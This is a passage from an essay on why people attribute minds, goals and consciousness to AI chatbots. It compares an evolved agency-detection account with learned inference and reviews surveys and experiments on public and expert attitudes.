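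The evidence from newborns fits bootstrapping best. Their preferences seem to appear too early to be entirely learned, but a chick that likes a scrambled hen as much as an intact one does not yet have much of a concept of an agent. If the theory also applies to minds, people inherit a tendency to notice certain cues, and perhaps to interpret efficient movement as goal-directed, but learn the standards for deciding what has beliefs or feelings.

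On this view, people could be born with an interest in walking figures and still change how readily they report one as adults. Szymanek and colleagues found that adults did change how readily they reported walkers when told that walkers were common or rare. The evidence that people learn their standards for attributing minds is less direct. Rainmaking rituals declined as people accepted a scientific view of rain, which suggests that teaching can change what people explain by appealing to minds. However, this evidence concerns storms, which are not much like chatbots.

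The combined position's claim that part of agency perception is inherited would be wrong if larger, preregistered studies found that newborns and chicks had no preference for the motion of living things, or if the chicks' preference depended on having felt their own movements in the dark.

The learned part of this position would be doubtful if children ascribed feelings to the same machines at the same ages regardless of their experience with machines and what their society taught them about minds. The position as a whole would give too little weight to the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD) if babies tended to see an agent when the evidence was ambiguous, before they could have learned to, and if people kept that bias as adults even when they knew that agents were rare and that seeing an agent that wasn't there was as harmful as missing one that was.

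## What does each account predict about people's reactions to AI?

Guthrie and Barrett were trying to explain belief in gods, but later writers have used HADD to explain why people see minds in chatbots. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that the mechanism that made our ancestors suspect a lion in the grass may also predispose people to perceive agency in systems like ChatGPT. Their main laboratory evidence is a 2019 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, who placed participants in an empty virtual forest that was either clear or misty. Participants reported more beings in the mist, but being told that the chance of meeting one was 95% rather than 5% had a larger effect. Reinecke and colleagues compare the present to that misty forest because people disagree about whether language models are tools or agents.

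This evidence fits Andersen's own predictive processing account better than it fits HADD, because the expectation with the largest effect came from the experimenters. A real case that Reinecke and colleagues discuss also fits Andersen's account better. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He had told the model that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Reinecke and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people's expectations shape their questions and the answers strengthen those expectations. Any strong expectation could start such a loop, whether or not it was inherited.

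Infants also treat language as a separate cue to agency. They will follow the "gaze" of an object that reacts to them, and in one experiment 12- and 13-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a furry box after only watching it beep in reply to an adult. According to Reinecke and colleagues, infants rely on conversation more than on self-propelled movement or a familiar shape. This supports the combined position more than HADD, because it shows that infants are sensitive to a cue rather than biased.

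### Are a chatbot's cues ambiguous?

HADD is about guessing from a faint sign whether an agent is nearby. Chatbot users are in a different situation, because they open the program themselves, and it responds to what they say within seconds and calls itself "I". Its makers chose many of these cues, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes such design choices from how users interpret them. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people see more conscious experience in a model that writes "I might be wrong", sounds emotional or refers to its own past.

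A bias makes the most difference when evidence is weak. Cautious observer A reported 70% of the animals behind the leaves, and liberal B reported 90%. Suppose the animals now walk into full view, so that the evidence from them lies 4 standard deviations above the evidence from wind instead of 1.8. With the same thresholds, A will report 99.7% of them and B 99.97%. HADD might therefore help explain why people thought ELIZA understood them, since its cues were weak. It adds much less to the explanation for a chatbot whose cues would convince even a cautious observer.

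*‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) uses HADD to explain people's attachment to chatbots and calls chatbots a "supernormal stimulus", an exaggerated version of a natural cue that provokes a stronger reaction than the real thing. For example, a bird may prefer an oversized artificial egg to its own. The comparison may be good, but it implies that the cues from chatbots are strong.

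A defender of HADD could reply that although the cues are clear, their meaning is not, because users can't tell whether there is a mind behind the words. But the argument that misses did more harm than false alarms does not transfer easily to this question, because it requires that our ancestors sometimes made both errors. They never met a fluent speaker without a mind, so assuming a mind behind fluent speech would never have been a false alarm, and selection could not have balanced the two errors.

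### An inherited expectation without a bias

In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that the standard evolutionary account explains why people react to chatbots immediately, but not why they keep reacting when they know the system has no mind, or why the reaction grows as systems improve. She proposes that for about two million years, responsive communication came only from bodies that had to keep themselves alive and could be hurt. Puppets, masks and recordings broke this link only partly, because a person was always behind them. In her view, the brain therefore treats fluent conversation as nearly certain evidence of a living agent, and what people know about language models does not affect the expectations that govern perception from moment to moment.

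This explanation improves on HADD because it does not depend on ambiguity or the consequences of errors. But the regularity also held throughout the childhood of every adult now alive, so they could have learned the same expectation. Nor does the impression's persistence after correction show that people inherited it, since learned responses can also be involuntary. Reading is learned, yet literate adults cannot look at a familiar word without reading it.

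Macrine's evidence that the reaction grows with capability is also weak. It includes research showing that users misjudge what language models can do, but a user can overestimate a calculator without thinking that it has a mind. Her argument doesn't show that every attribution of agency is mistaken, either. She accepts that language models can make things happen and solve problems in a goal-directed way, though she denies that they maintain themselves as living things do. A user who says that a chatbot is pursuing a goal may therefore be right by her own account.

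### The predictions compared

To derive predictions from HADD, we have to assume that the device responds to conversation as well as to rustling sounds, and that experience does little to change the device. For the combined position, we have to assume that people are born attending to turn-taking, among other cues.

| | HADD | Learned inference | Combined position | Could the result decide between them? |
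|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human-like cues | More attribution | More attribution | More attribution | No, all three agree |
| Ambiguity | Thin or unclear cues produce a lean towards "agent" | People fall back on what they expected, which may be "no agent" | Same as learned inference, though turn-taking still attracts attention | Yes, if experimenters control the expectations |
| Threat | More attribution, in versions where fear strengthens the bias | No effect, unless the threat is itself evidence of an agent | Same as learned inference | Partly, since some versions of HADD do not need fear |
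| Experience with AI | Little change | A rise or a fall, depending on what use teaches | First reactions stay, considered judgements change | Only if researchers measure what use taught |
| Technical knowledge | Experts react like everyone else, at least when hurried | Experts differ in line with what they have learned | Experts differ more in judgements about feelings than in first reactions | Yes, if researchers assign the training at random |
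| Labels and framing | Little effect | An effect, especially on people who know little about AI | More effect on ascribing feelings than on the sense of talking to someone | Partly, since a weak label may tell people nothing new |
| Culture | A similar lean everywhere | Differences that follow local ideas about minds | Similar first reactions, different standards | Differences would count against HADD, but similarity decides nothing |
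| Change over time | Stable across generations | Less attribution among people who grow up learning that machines can be fluent without minds | Standards change, attention to turn-taking does not | Yes, but only over decades |
| Correction | Stated beliefs change, the impression stays | Both change, unless the expectation is deeply ingrained | Stated beliefs change, the sense of talking to someone stays | Only if both change |

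Several well-known findings do not help us choose between the accounts. Macrine cites an experiment with 2,165 participants in which adding a synthetic voice to a language model made people anthropomorphise it more, but all of the accounts predict this. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews evidence that lonely people anthropomorphise AI more, but a wish for company could lower the threshold for a learned judgement as easily as for an inherited detector.

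Studies of framing have produced different results. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, found that a short video presenting language models as companions led people to credit them with more mental capacities. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether news stories used human-like or computational metaphors and found no effect. Stone's result could support HADD, but readers may also have learned nothing useful from the stories.

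The reasoning about culture comes from research on a related tendency to explain nature by its purposes. Rottman (2017) reasoned that if this tendency is universal, it should also appear in China, which has a very different philosophical and religious history. But a universal tendency could still be learned, because children everywhere grow up talking to people. There is some evidence of cultural differences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that animist beliefs made East Asian participants more likely to attribute thought to robots, but made Western participants more likely to attribute emotion. HADD's defenders could reply that culture affects only what people do with a shared intuition. *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* takes this view, arguing that animist societies had rules for dealing with non-human beings and that modern chatbot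 users have none.

### When more use leads to more attribution

Macrine cites a finding that frequent users of ChatGPT attribute more consciousness to it than occasional users do. Learned inference can explain this result, but it could also have explained the opposite.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has beliefs. It then completes ten tasks for her, and she thinks each success was 1.2 times as likely if it has beliefs as if it does not. Her odds that it has beliefs should rise from 1:4 to about 1.5:1, or a 61% chance. In this case, using the chatbot has given her evidence that it is competent, so she becomes more inclined to attribute beliefs to it.

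Another user raises her estimate that a chatbot has beliefs from 20% to 70% after a single fluent reply, because she thinks few programs without beliefs could write so well. Over the following months, she sees it invent references and contradict itself in the same polished prose. If she learns from this that programs without beliefs can often write fluently, her estimate should fall almost back to 20%. If most users are like her and still attribute more agency to chatbots the more they use them, that counts against learned inference.

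Researchers therefore need to find out what people have learned from using chatbots before they interpret the trend. If evidence of competence drives it, people whose chatbots performed well should attribute the most agency to them, and attributions of goals and beliefs should rise more than attributions of feelings. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that a model's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's feelings predicted how far people anthropomorphised it, but its competence did not. This result doesn't fit the explanation well, but the study measured anthropomorphism in general, and competence might still affect whether people think a model has goals.

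People who already see minds in machines may also use chatbots more. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2023), in *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, report that mind perception increased after exposure, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. A fixed detector gives no reason to expect such an increase. Reinecke and colleagues' feedback loop does, but in that case learning explains the increase.

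### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Macrine proposes an experiment in which everyone learns that two chatbots run on the same model and have no inner life. One uses only text, and the other adds a voice and speaks in the first person. She predicts that people will describe both the same way, but confide more in the one with a voice and treat it more like a person. The experiment would test whether people's reactions can differ from their stated beliefs, but not whether those reactions are inherited, because a deeply ingrained habit would have the same effect.

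A better test would cross technical training with time pressure. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, by Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), provides a model. The researchers asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena, including unwarranted ones like "it rains so that plants can grow". Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of the unwarranted explanations than those with unlimited time, though they remained accurate on control statements. Overall, the physical scientists accepted fewer than students or other adults their age, but about as many as humanities scholars. Without the humanities scholars for comparison, the researchers might have mistaken an effect of education in general for an effect of scientific training.

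The experiment would also have to record what people decide, not just how fast they decide. In *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) showed people pictures of a robot with a mental description ("iCub understood that the girl wants the ball") and a mechanical one ("iCub tracked the girl's hand movements"). People switched from the mechanical description to the mental one about 0.37 seconds faster than the other way, but not more often.

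Researchers could randomly assign several hundred people with no background in computing to a course on how AI programs work or an equally demanding course on history. Everyone would then watch simple programs play short games. Half the programs would choose moves that led to a particular outcome, and half would move at random. Participants would know these proportions and lose the same amount of money for either kind of error. They would say whether each program was trying to reach the outcome, some within three seconds and others with no time limit. Because the researchers would know the correct answers, they could calculate d′ and c. Control questions, such as whether a program had repeated a move, would show whether hurried people say "yes" more often to any question.

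Participants would also talk to a chatbot and say, under the same time limits, whether it understood them and whether it felt anything. These should be separate questions because *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) treats attributions of experience and of intelligence as distinct. Nobody knows the correct answers, so the researchers could only compare the groups.

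The best result for HADD would be that hurried participants favoured "trying" whatever their training, and that training reduced this tendency only in people with time to think. Even then, participants might have learned the tendency from a lifetime among people. The researchers could then run thousands of hurried trials with immediate feedback. If the tendency survived, it would resemble the chickens' fixed assumption that light comes from above, and an inherited bias would become much more likely. If it disappeared, learning would be the simpler explanation.

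HADD would lose support if hurried participants showed no tendency towards "trying", or if training reduced that tendency as much in hurried participants as in others. The combined position predicts that training will have little effect on hurried judgements about goals, but will change whether people attribute feelings to the chatbot, with or without a time limit. If participants passed a test on the material but training changed none of these judgements, learned inference would be wrong about the effect of technical knowledge, or at least of the amount people can learn in one course.

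## What do members of the public attribute to AI systems?

The evidence that users of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, credited it with understanding is mostly anecdotal. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues began running experiments on how people react to computers, and concluded that "computers are social actors". They meant that people automatically treat a computer as they would a person whenever it gives social cues, such as praise for a job well done.

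Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation much like Macrine's. They argued that social cues from a computer trigger reactions that evolved when only living things behaved socially. They distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious belief that takes effort to keep up. On their view, someone can be polite to a computer without thinking that it has feelings, and experience with computers should not change these reactions.

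### Politeness to a desktop computer

One of their best-known experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually rate an interviewer's performance more kindly when she asks about it herself than when someone else asks. A desktop computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the session on the same computer, and ten on an identical computer in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if the students were being polite to the computer that had taught them.

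*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, using the original script. This time the average was 5.7 on both computers.

Heyselaar suggests that the original students were polite because a computer that behaved socially was new to them. They used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing. Other researchers have found similar social reactions to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Heyselaar infers that the reaction fades once a technology is familiar, and expects people to stop treating today's chatbots as social actors too. But it is hard to see any reason, other than the results themselves, to count a chatbot as familiar in 2003 and a robot as new in 2016.

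The original effect may also not have been real. The difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a difference in politeness, and very small experiments often exaggerate effects. Heyselaar mentions another possibility, that people now assume all computers share data and so were polite to both computers. This fits the new averages, which were close to that of the original polite group, though the students in the two studies lived in different countries and decades.

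The replication is evidence against an inherited reaction that experience cannot change. If people once had this reaction and it has faded, that supports learned inference. The replication is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the experimenters deliberately removed most signs of a personality from the computer, which never called itself "I" or claimed to have emotions.

### How many people think AI is conscious?

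The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has repeatedly asked US adults about AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the answers from late 2024. Of 1,099 people in a nationally representative sample, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% did not, and 38% were not sure.

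The share answering "yes" had been between 18% and 20% in 2021 and 2023, so it hardly changed as ChatGPT appeared and spread. However, *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that people came to perceive more mind in AI on the survey's broader measure between 2021 and 2023. All the accounts predict that more human-like systems will lead to more attribution, so the steady 17 to 20% is a slight problem for each of them. One reason for the steadiness may be that many people had not encountered the new systems, since only 29% of the 2024 sample had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI.

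Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. These people knew AI much better (64% had talked to one), but only 11% believed that sentient AI existed. Experience may not explain their scepticism, because they were also more educated, more liberal and less religious. In the same data, people with more exposure to AI products and stories tended to perceive more mind in AI. Both patterns are only correlations, and they point in opposite directions, so they support neither account over the other.

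The figures also depend heavily on the question. In a 2024 survey, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked Americans about phenomenal consciousness (experiences that feel like something) and counted everyone who saw some possibility of it in large language models, as summarised in *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites global surveys about whether an AI has ever *seemed* conscious. The AIMS researchers have asked about existing AI in general and, in 2023, about ChatGPT by name.

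| What the question was about | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any possibility that language models have experiences | US adults, 2024 | A majority saw some |
| Whether an AI has ever seemed conscious | People in several countries | About a third said yes |
| Whether any existing robot or AI is sentient | US adults, 2024 | 17% said yes |
| Whether ChatGPT is sentient | US adults, 2023 | 10% said yes |

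These results are compatible. A person might once have felt that a chatbot was conscious, think there is a small chance that it was, and still answer "no" when asked whether it is.

The University of Waterloo nevertheless announced Colombatto and Fleming's result under a headline saying that most people think AI is conscious, which changes the result's meaning. Suppose that 100 people rate a chatbot's capacity for experience from 0 to 100. Forty answer 0, fifty answer 10, and ten answer 80. Then 60% attribute some experience to the chatbot, but the average rating is only 13, and just 10% rate it above the middle of the scale.

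A rating of 10 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the chatbot certainly has a faint kind of experience, or that there is a one in ten chance that it has any. The second answer is hardly a mistake when there is no accepted theory of consciousness. Comșa argues for agnosticism about AI consciousness, but an agnostic who answered honestly would be counted as attributing some consciousness to AI. Comșa also mentions a 2023 study in which most people attributed at least some degree of consciousness to a voice chatbot, the language model GPT-3, and even a robot vacuum cleaner, so the question sets a very low bar for counting someone as attributing consciousness.

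Comșa points out that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things when they compare the two. In the 2024 AIMS sample, far more people said "no" than "yes" to sentient AI, and people who see minds everywhere would be unlikely to answer that way. But nobody knows the correct answer, so the survey can't show a response bias in either direction.

### Reasoning without intentions

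Asking people whether AI systems are conscious does not show whether they think the systems have goals. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with videos about language models. In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI rated from 1 to 7 how far the models have each of 40 mental capacities.

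The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups by finding which ratings rose and fell together. The average rating was 4.60 for the "cognitive" group, which includes reasoning and remembering, 1.75 for the "emotional" group and 1.12 for the "physiological" group. People were willing to say that language models reason, but almost nobody thought they have bodily states.

The name "emotional" is misleading, because this group also includes having intentions, holding beliefs and having thoughts. In a second study in August 2025, the researchers used only five items from the group (intentions, beliefs, thoughts, free will and self-awareness), none of which is an emotion. These five averaged 2.19, while reasoning, knowing, remembering, computing and intelligence averaged 5.22. So when asked directly, most people put a language model's intentions much closer to its feelings than to its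 reasoning.

Participants readily said that language models know things but mostly denied that they hold beliefs, which is strange because philosophers usually treat knowing something as a way of believing it. Participants may have meant only that the models contain the information. If so, a high rating for "knowing things" does not show that someone has attributed a mind to the model in any strong sense.

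Macrine cites a systematic review which found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents while acknowledging that the agents have none. They did so most reliably when the system used language and responded to their actions. Defenders of an inherited response could say that the impression of a mind persists even when people believe there isn't one. But the users may simply have been adopting the intentional stance, like Dennett's electrician talking about what lightning wants. The finding does not show which explanation is right.

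People also seem to use different evidence when they judge feeling and ability. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking made a chatbot seem conscious more than appearing knowledgeable did. Some respondents took a cue as a sign of consciousness while others took the same cue as a sign against it. This disagreement favours learned inference. Someone who has learned that chatbots imitate people might become more suspicious on reading "I feel sad", whereas an inherited detector should shift everyone's judgement in roughly the same direction.

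People who see a mind in a chatbot don't necessarily trust what it says. Comșa reports that in a 2025 study of trust by Colombatto and colleagues, people who attributed more consciousness to a model tended to be *less* willing to follow its advice. This is another correlation, and it is compatible with every account of why people attribute agency to AI.

### Machines, tools or companions

Before rating the 40 capacities, most of Chen and colleagues' participants watched one of three videos, each up to five minutes long. One explained how language models produce text, one explained what they are useful for, and one described them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The videos shared a narrator, a style and much of their script. The remaining participants watched no video.

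| Group of capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional", including intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained after the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. It appeared again in the second study, with 604 new participants. The videos about machines and tools did not lower the ratings compared with no video, perhaps because people who already regarded language models as machines learned little from being told so.

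Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, they could show that the message caused the difference, at least for a few minutes. The result favours learned inference over a fixed detector, which should respond to how a system behaves rather than to a description of it. But the effect may be shallow. In the second study, participants also answered factual questions using replies from a fictitious model called Theta, and those who had watched the companion video agreed with it about as often as everyone else.

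Theta was also unreliable, as half of its replies were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated language models after working with these replies gave cognitive ratings of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them before. For the tool video, the figures were 4.79 and 5.33. Ratings of the "emotional" group did not change detectably. The lower cognitive ratings match what learned inference predicts when a system turns out to be less competent than expected, but the effect was not significant across all four groups together, so the evidence is modest.

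### A month of conversations

People also encounter competing descriptions of AI outside experiments. Chen and colleagues cite surveys in which members of the public compared AI to things as different as tools and genies. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's behaviour could shift people from one such view to another. In their study, about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

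The researchers gave participants warmer or colder versions of the same language model, Llama 3.1. They made these versions by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity as it wrote. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion, and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the cold versions were formal and impersonal. They also randomly decided whether each participant would discuss personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations.

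Each week, participants rated their chatbot from 0 ("more like a tool") to 100 ("more like a friend"). Those with a warm version rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend" than those with a cold one, although the average participant still thought of it as more of a tool. This difference appeared by the first week and changed little afterwards.

At the end of the month, the researchers asked participants how conscious AI assistants *seem* and, separately, whether they *are* conscious. They combined the second question with others about emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. On scales from 0 to 100, participants who had talked to a warm version of the chatbot rated AI 11.0 points higher on how conscious it seems and 4.9 points higher on the combined measure. Most still believed that AI is not conscious. Talking about personal matters and using a chatbot with a memory each added about five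 points to how conscious AI seemed.

Four weeks of conversations left the two groups with different beliefs about AI, even though participants' enthusiasm faded as the novelty wore off. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also felt less understood as the weeks went on. Heyselaar, by contrast, expects people's social reactions to chatbots to fade along with their enthusiasm.

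Politeness did not seem to fade either. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, even though it took a little extra time. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it in only one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is correlational.

In the separate study, a month after a single session, people who had talked to a warm version were no more likely than the others to think that AI is conscious. This also seems to show that people need repeated contact to change their minds, which gradual learning would explain but a fixed detector gives no reason to expect. However, a single conversation might have had an effect that wore off, since these people had not used the chatbot for a month when they answered, while people in the main study answered on the day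 of their last conversation.

The experiment also doesn't show that using chatbots makes people more inclined to see them as conscious. The researchers asked about consciousness only at the end and compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so the warm ones could have raised people's estimates or the cold ones could have lowered them. To find out which happened, researchers would have to question the same people before, during and after a period of use. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Andreea Zaman and Scott Hale propose a longitudinal study of when users begin to see minds in AI.

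What people learn from a chatbot must depend partly on what it tells them about itself. The warm versions claimed experiences they had not had, while many commercial chatbots do the opposite. When Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, it replied, "The short answer? No." Such a reply is poor evidence of whether the model is conscious, because it probably results from how its developers trained it, but users may still believe it. The learned-inference account therefore predicts that heavy use of one product could increase attribution while heavy use of another reduces it.

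Participants liked and became attached to the moderately warm version more than the warmest one. This counts against the idea that chatbots are a supernormal stimulus, like the oversized eggs some birds prefer, because a more exaggerated cue should then be more appealing. But belief that AI is conscious rose steadily with warmth, so an exaggerated cue may still persuade people even if they find it unpleasant.

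### Loneliness

Several studies have found that lonely people anthropomorphise AI more, but loneliness may not be the cause. In the survey before Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Such use was more common among younger people, and much more common among heavy users of AI. Age and heavy use could therefore produce a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism even if loneliness and anthropomorphism didn't affect each other.

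Seeing a chatbot as a friend could also make people lonelier, if it leads them to neglect their human friends. The experiment gives some evidence against this. The warm versions made AI seem considerably more conscious but had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated improvement was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). However, four weeks of short conversations may be too little to change anyone's social life.

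To test whether loneliness makes people see minds in chatbots, researchers would have to make participants feel more or less lonely and then ask whether they think a chatbot has a mind. Even a clear effect would be consistent with both an evolved bias and a learned inference.

### Giving AI too little credit

People can also attribute too little to AI. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating for the five cognitive capacities in Chen and colleagues' study fell from 5.58 to 5.22. Language models became more capable during that time, so ratings that tracked ability should have risen. Ratings of intentions, beliefs and the other "emotional" items stayed about the same.

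The drop is small, and a rating of 5.22 out of 7 still credits language models with some ability to reason. The two groups also differed slightly, because the researchers selected the first by how much people said they knew about AI and the second by how often they used it. They suggest that the ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing facts may reasonably lower her opinion of it, then fail to raise it when a better model comes out. Her outdated experience would then lead her to underestimate the new model, just as outdated experience can lead someone else to mistake a fluent program for a person.

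If this is common, it favours learned inference. People who rely on old evidence can see too much agency or too little, depending on what the evidence was. HADD mainly predicts that people will see too much, so its defenders would have to explain why people became less impressed by systems that gave stronger signs of intelligence.

The low ratings for "having intentions" may be a more serious case of underattribution. A coding assistant that reruns a failing test, tries another repair and stops when the test passes is adjusting its behaviour to reach an outcome, so a person who watched this and denied that it had any goal would be wrong. But Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general and did not show participants a system at work. Participants may also have thought that an intention requires more than a goal, such as a conscious plan. They could then deny that a model has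 intentions and still agree that the coding assistant was trying to get the test to pass.

A quarter of the 2024 AIMS sample thought that sentient AI was impossible, but nobody can yet show that they are underestimating AI's capacity for feelings. Researchers could check for underestimation of goals in an experiment with simple game-playing programs, because they could count every goal that participants missed.

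## Do AI researchers attribute less than the public does?

If people learn when to attribute minds to machines, AI researchers should judge AI systems differently from people who only use them. But researchers might not attribute less, because knowing how a system works may help them notice abilities that others miss.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults. The main questions were about subjective experience, which the survey described as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, for example by seeing things or feeling pain.

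| Chance that an AI system with subjective experience... | AI researchers (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| already existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Some respondents instead named the year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 50%, and the median answer was 2050 in both groups. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of forecast, they found no significant difference between AI researchers and the public. AI researchers were slightly more sceptical than the public that AI had subjective experience in 2024, but they gave a significantly lower chance that it *never* will.

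Answers varied widely around the median in both groups. A quarter of AI researchers put the chance that AI already had experiences at 10% or more, and a quarter of the public put it at 25% or more.

The gap in 2024 may have been wider than these figures suggest, because Dreksler and colleagues recruited the public through Prolific. In the AIMS survey later that year, Prolific volunteers were less likely than a nationally representative sample to believe that sentient AI existed. The AI researchers may also have been unrepresentative, since only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. However, the invitation did not mention consciousness, so it should not have attracted people with a special interest in the subject.

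AI researchers also overestimated how readily other people attribute experience to AI. Their median guess for the public's answer for 2034 was 50%, but the actual answer was 30%. They also guessed 50% for their colleagues, whose actual answer was 25%. An expert's impression that people widely see minds in AI is therefore poor evidence that they do.

### Motives without feelings

Before the main questions, respondents estimated when an AI system would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. The table shows the share who thought an AI system already had each one.

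| Capacity, as the survey defined it | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and being aware of the world | 41% | 25% |
| Intelligence: achieving goals in a wide variety of environments | 40% | 59% |
| Motivation: having and acting on desires and preferences | 26% | 14% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% |
| Pleasure, pain and similar states | 11% | 6% |
| Free will: forming intentions and freely making decisions | 10% | 10% |
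| Self-awareness | 8% | 11% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% |

AI researchers were nearly twice as likely as the public to say that AI has motives, but no more likely to say that it has subjective experience, perhaps partly because researchers separate the two more sharply. When Dreksler and colleagues asked what agency requires, 27% of AI researchers included subjective experience, compared with 45% of the public. For emotions, the figures were 23% and 43%.

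Intelligence was the only capacity that the public attributed to AI much more than AI researchers did. The researchers may have interpreted the phrase "a wide variety of environments" more strictly, because it resembles a technical definition of *general* intelligence.

None of these questions measures how many people think AI systems have goals. The motivation question mentions desires, the intelligence question is about ability, and the free will question combines forming intentions with deciding freely. Someone who thinks a chess program pursues checkmate and does nothing else could answer "no" to all three.

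Wording also affected the answers about feelings. Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of the AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems that can suffer would exist. The median estimate was 0% for 2024 and 40% for 2100. The 2100 figure was well below the 70% for systems with subjective experience, although the definition of subjective experience had mentioned pain.

### Does a good therapist need feelings?

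The two groups disagreed most consistently about which skills require experience. Among the public, 68% thought that an AI system would need experience to match a skilled human therapist, 61% to be a fair judge and 56% to write a complex book. Among AI researchers, the figures were 43%, 33% and 34%, and no task on the list reached a majority.

People who agree about current AI may respond differently to future systems. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that a chatbot has experiences, and that good counselling is five times as likely from a program that has them as from one that does not. After seeing the chatbot counsel someone well, she should raise her estimate to about 5%. Ben, an AI researcher, starts at 4% and thinks good counselling is only 1.25 times as likely, so he also ends up at about 5%. If the chatbot then does equally well at a second, unrelated task, and each of them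 considers this as strong evidence as the counselling, Ann should go up to about 20% and Ben to only about 6%.

The share of people who believe sentient AI exists was still about 17% in 2026, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). If most people reasoned like Ann, it should have grown as the models improved. People may have concluded that the tasks did not require experience after all, as learned inference allows, or they may not have seen AI do them.

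### Other experts and later surveys

Dreksler and colleagues collected their data more than two years before the current models appeared, and AI researchers may have since changed their minds. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, forecasters, and specialists in AI and digital minds, in February and March 2025. The median respondent gave a 4.5% chance that a computer system with subjective experience would exist by 2025, rising to 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050.

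The 4.5% is higher than the 1% that AI researchers gave a year earlier, even though Caviola and Saad told respondents to count only systems with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare. This does not show that expert opinion had shifted, because they recruited partly through groups that study digital minds and warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think the subject important. These experts were more worried about underattribution than overattribution in one respect, because they expected the public to greatly underestimate how much welfare digital minds could have.

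In older surveys, people who study minds were similarly doubtful that AI of the time was conscious, but more open to the possibility for future AI. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 82% of philosophers rejected, or leaned against, the view that AI systems were conscious at the time, and only 3% favoured it. For future systems, 39% were in favour and 27% against. At a conference on consciousness in 2018 and 2019, about two thirds of the experts surveyed thought that present or future machines could be conscious.

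### A program called UNDERSTAND

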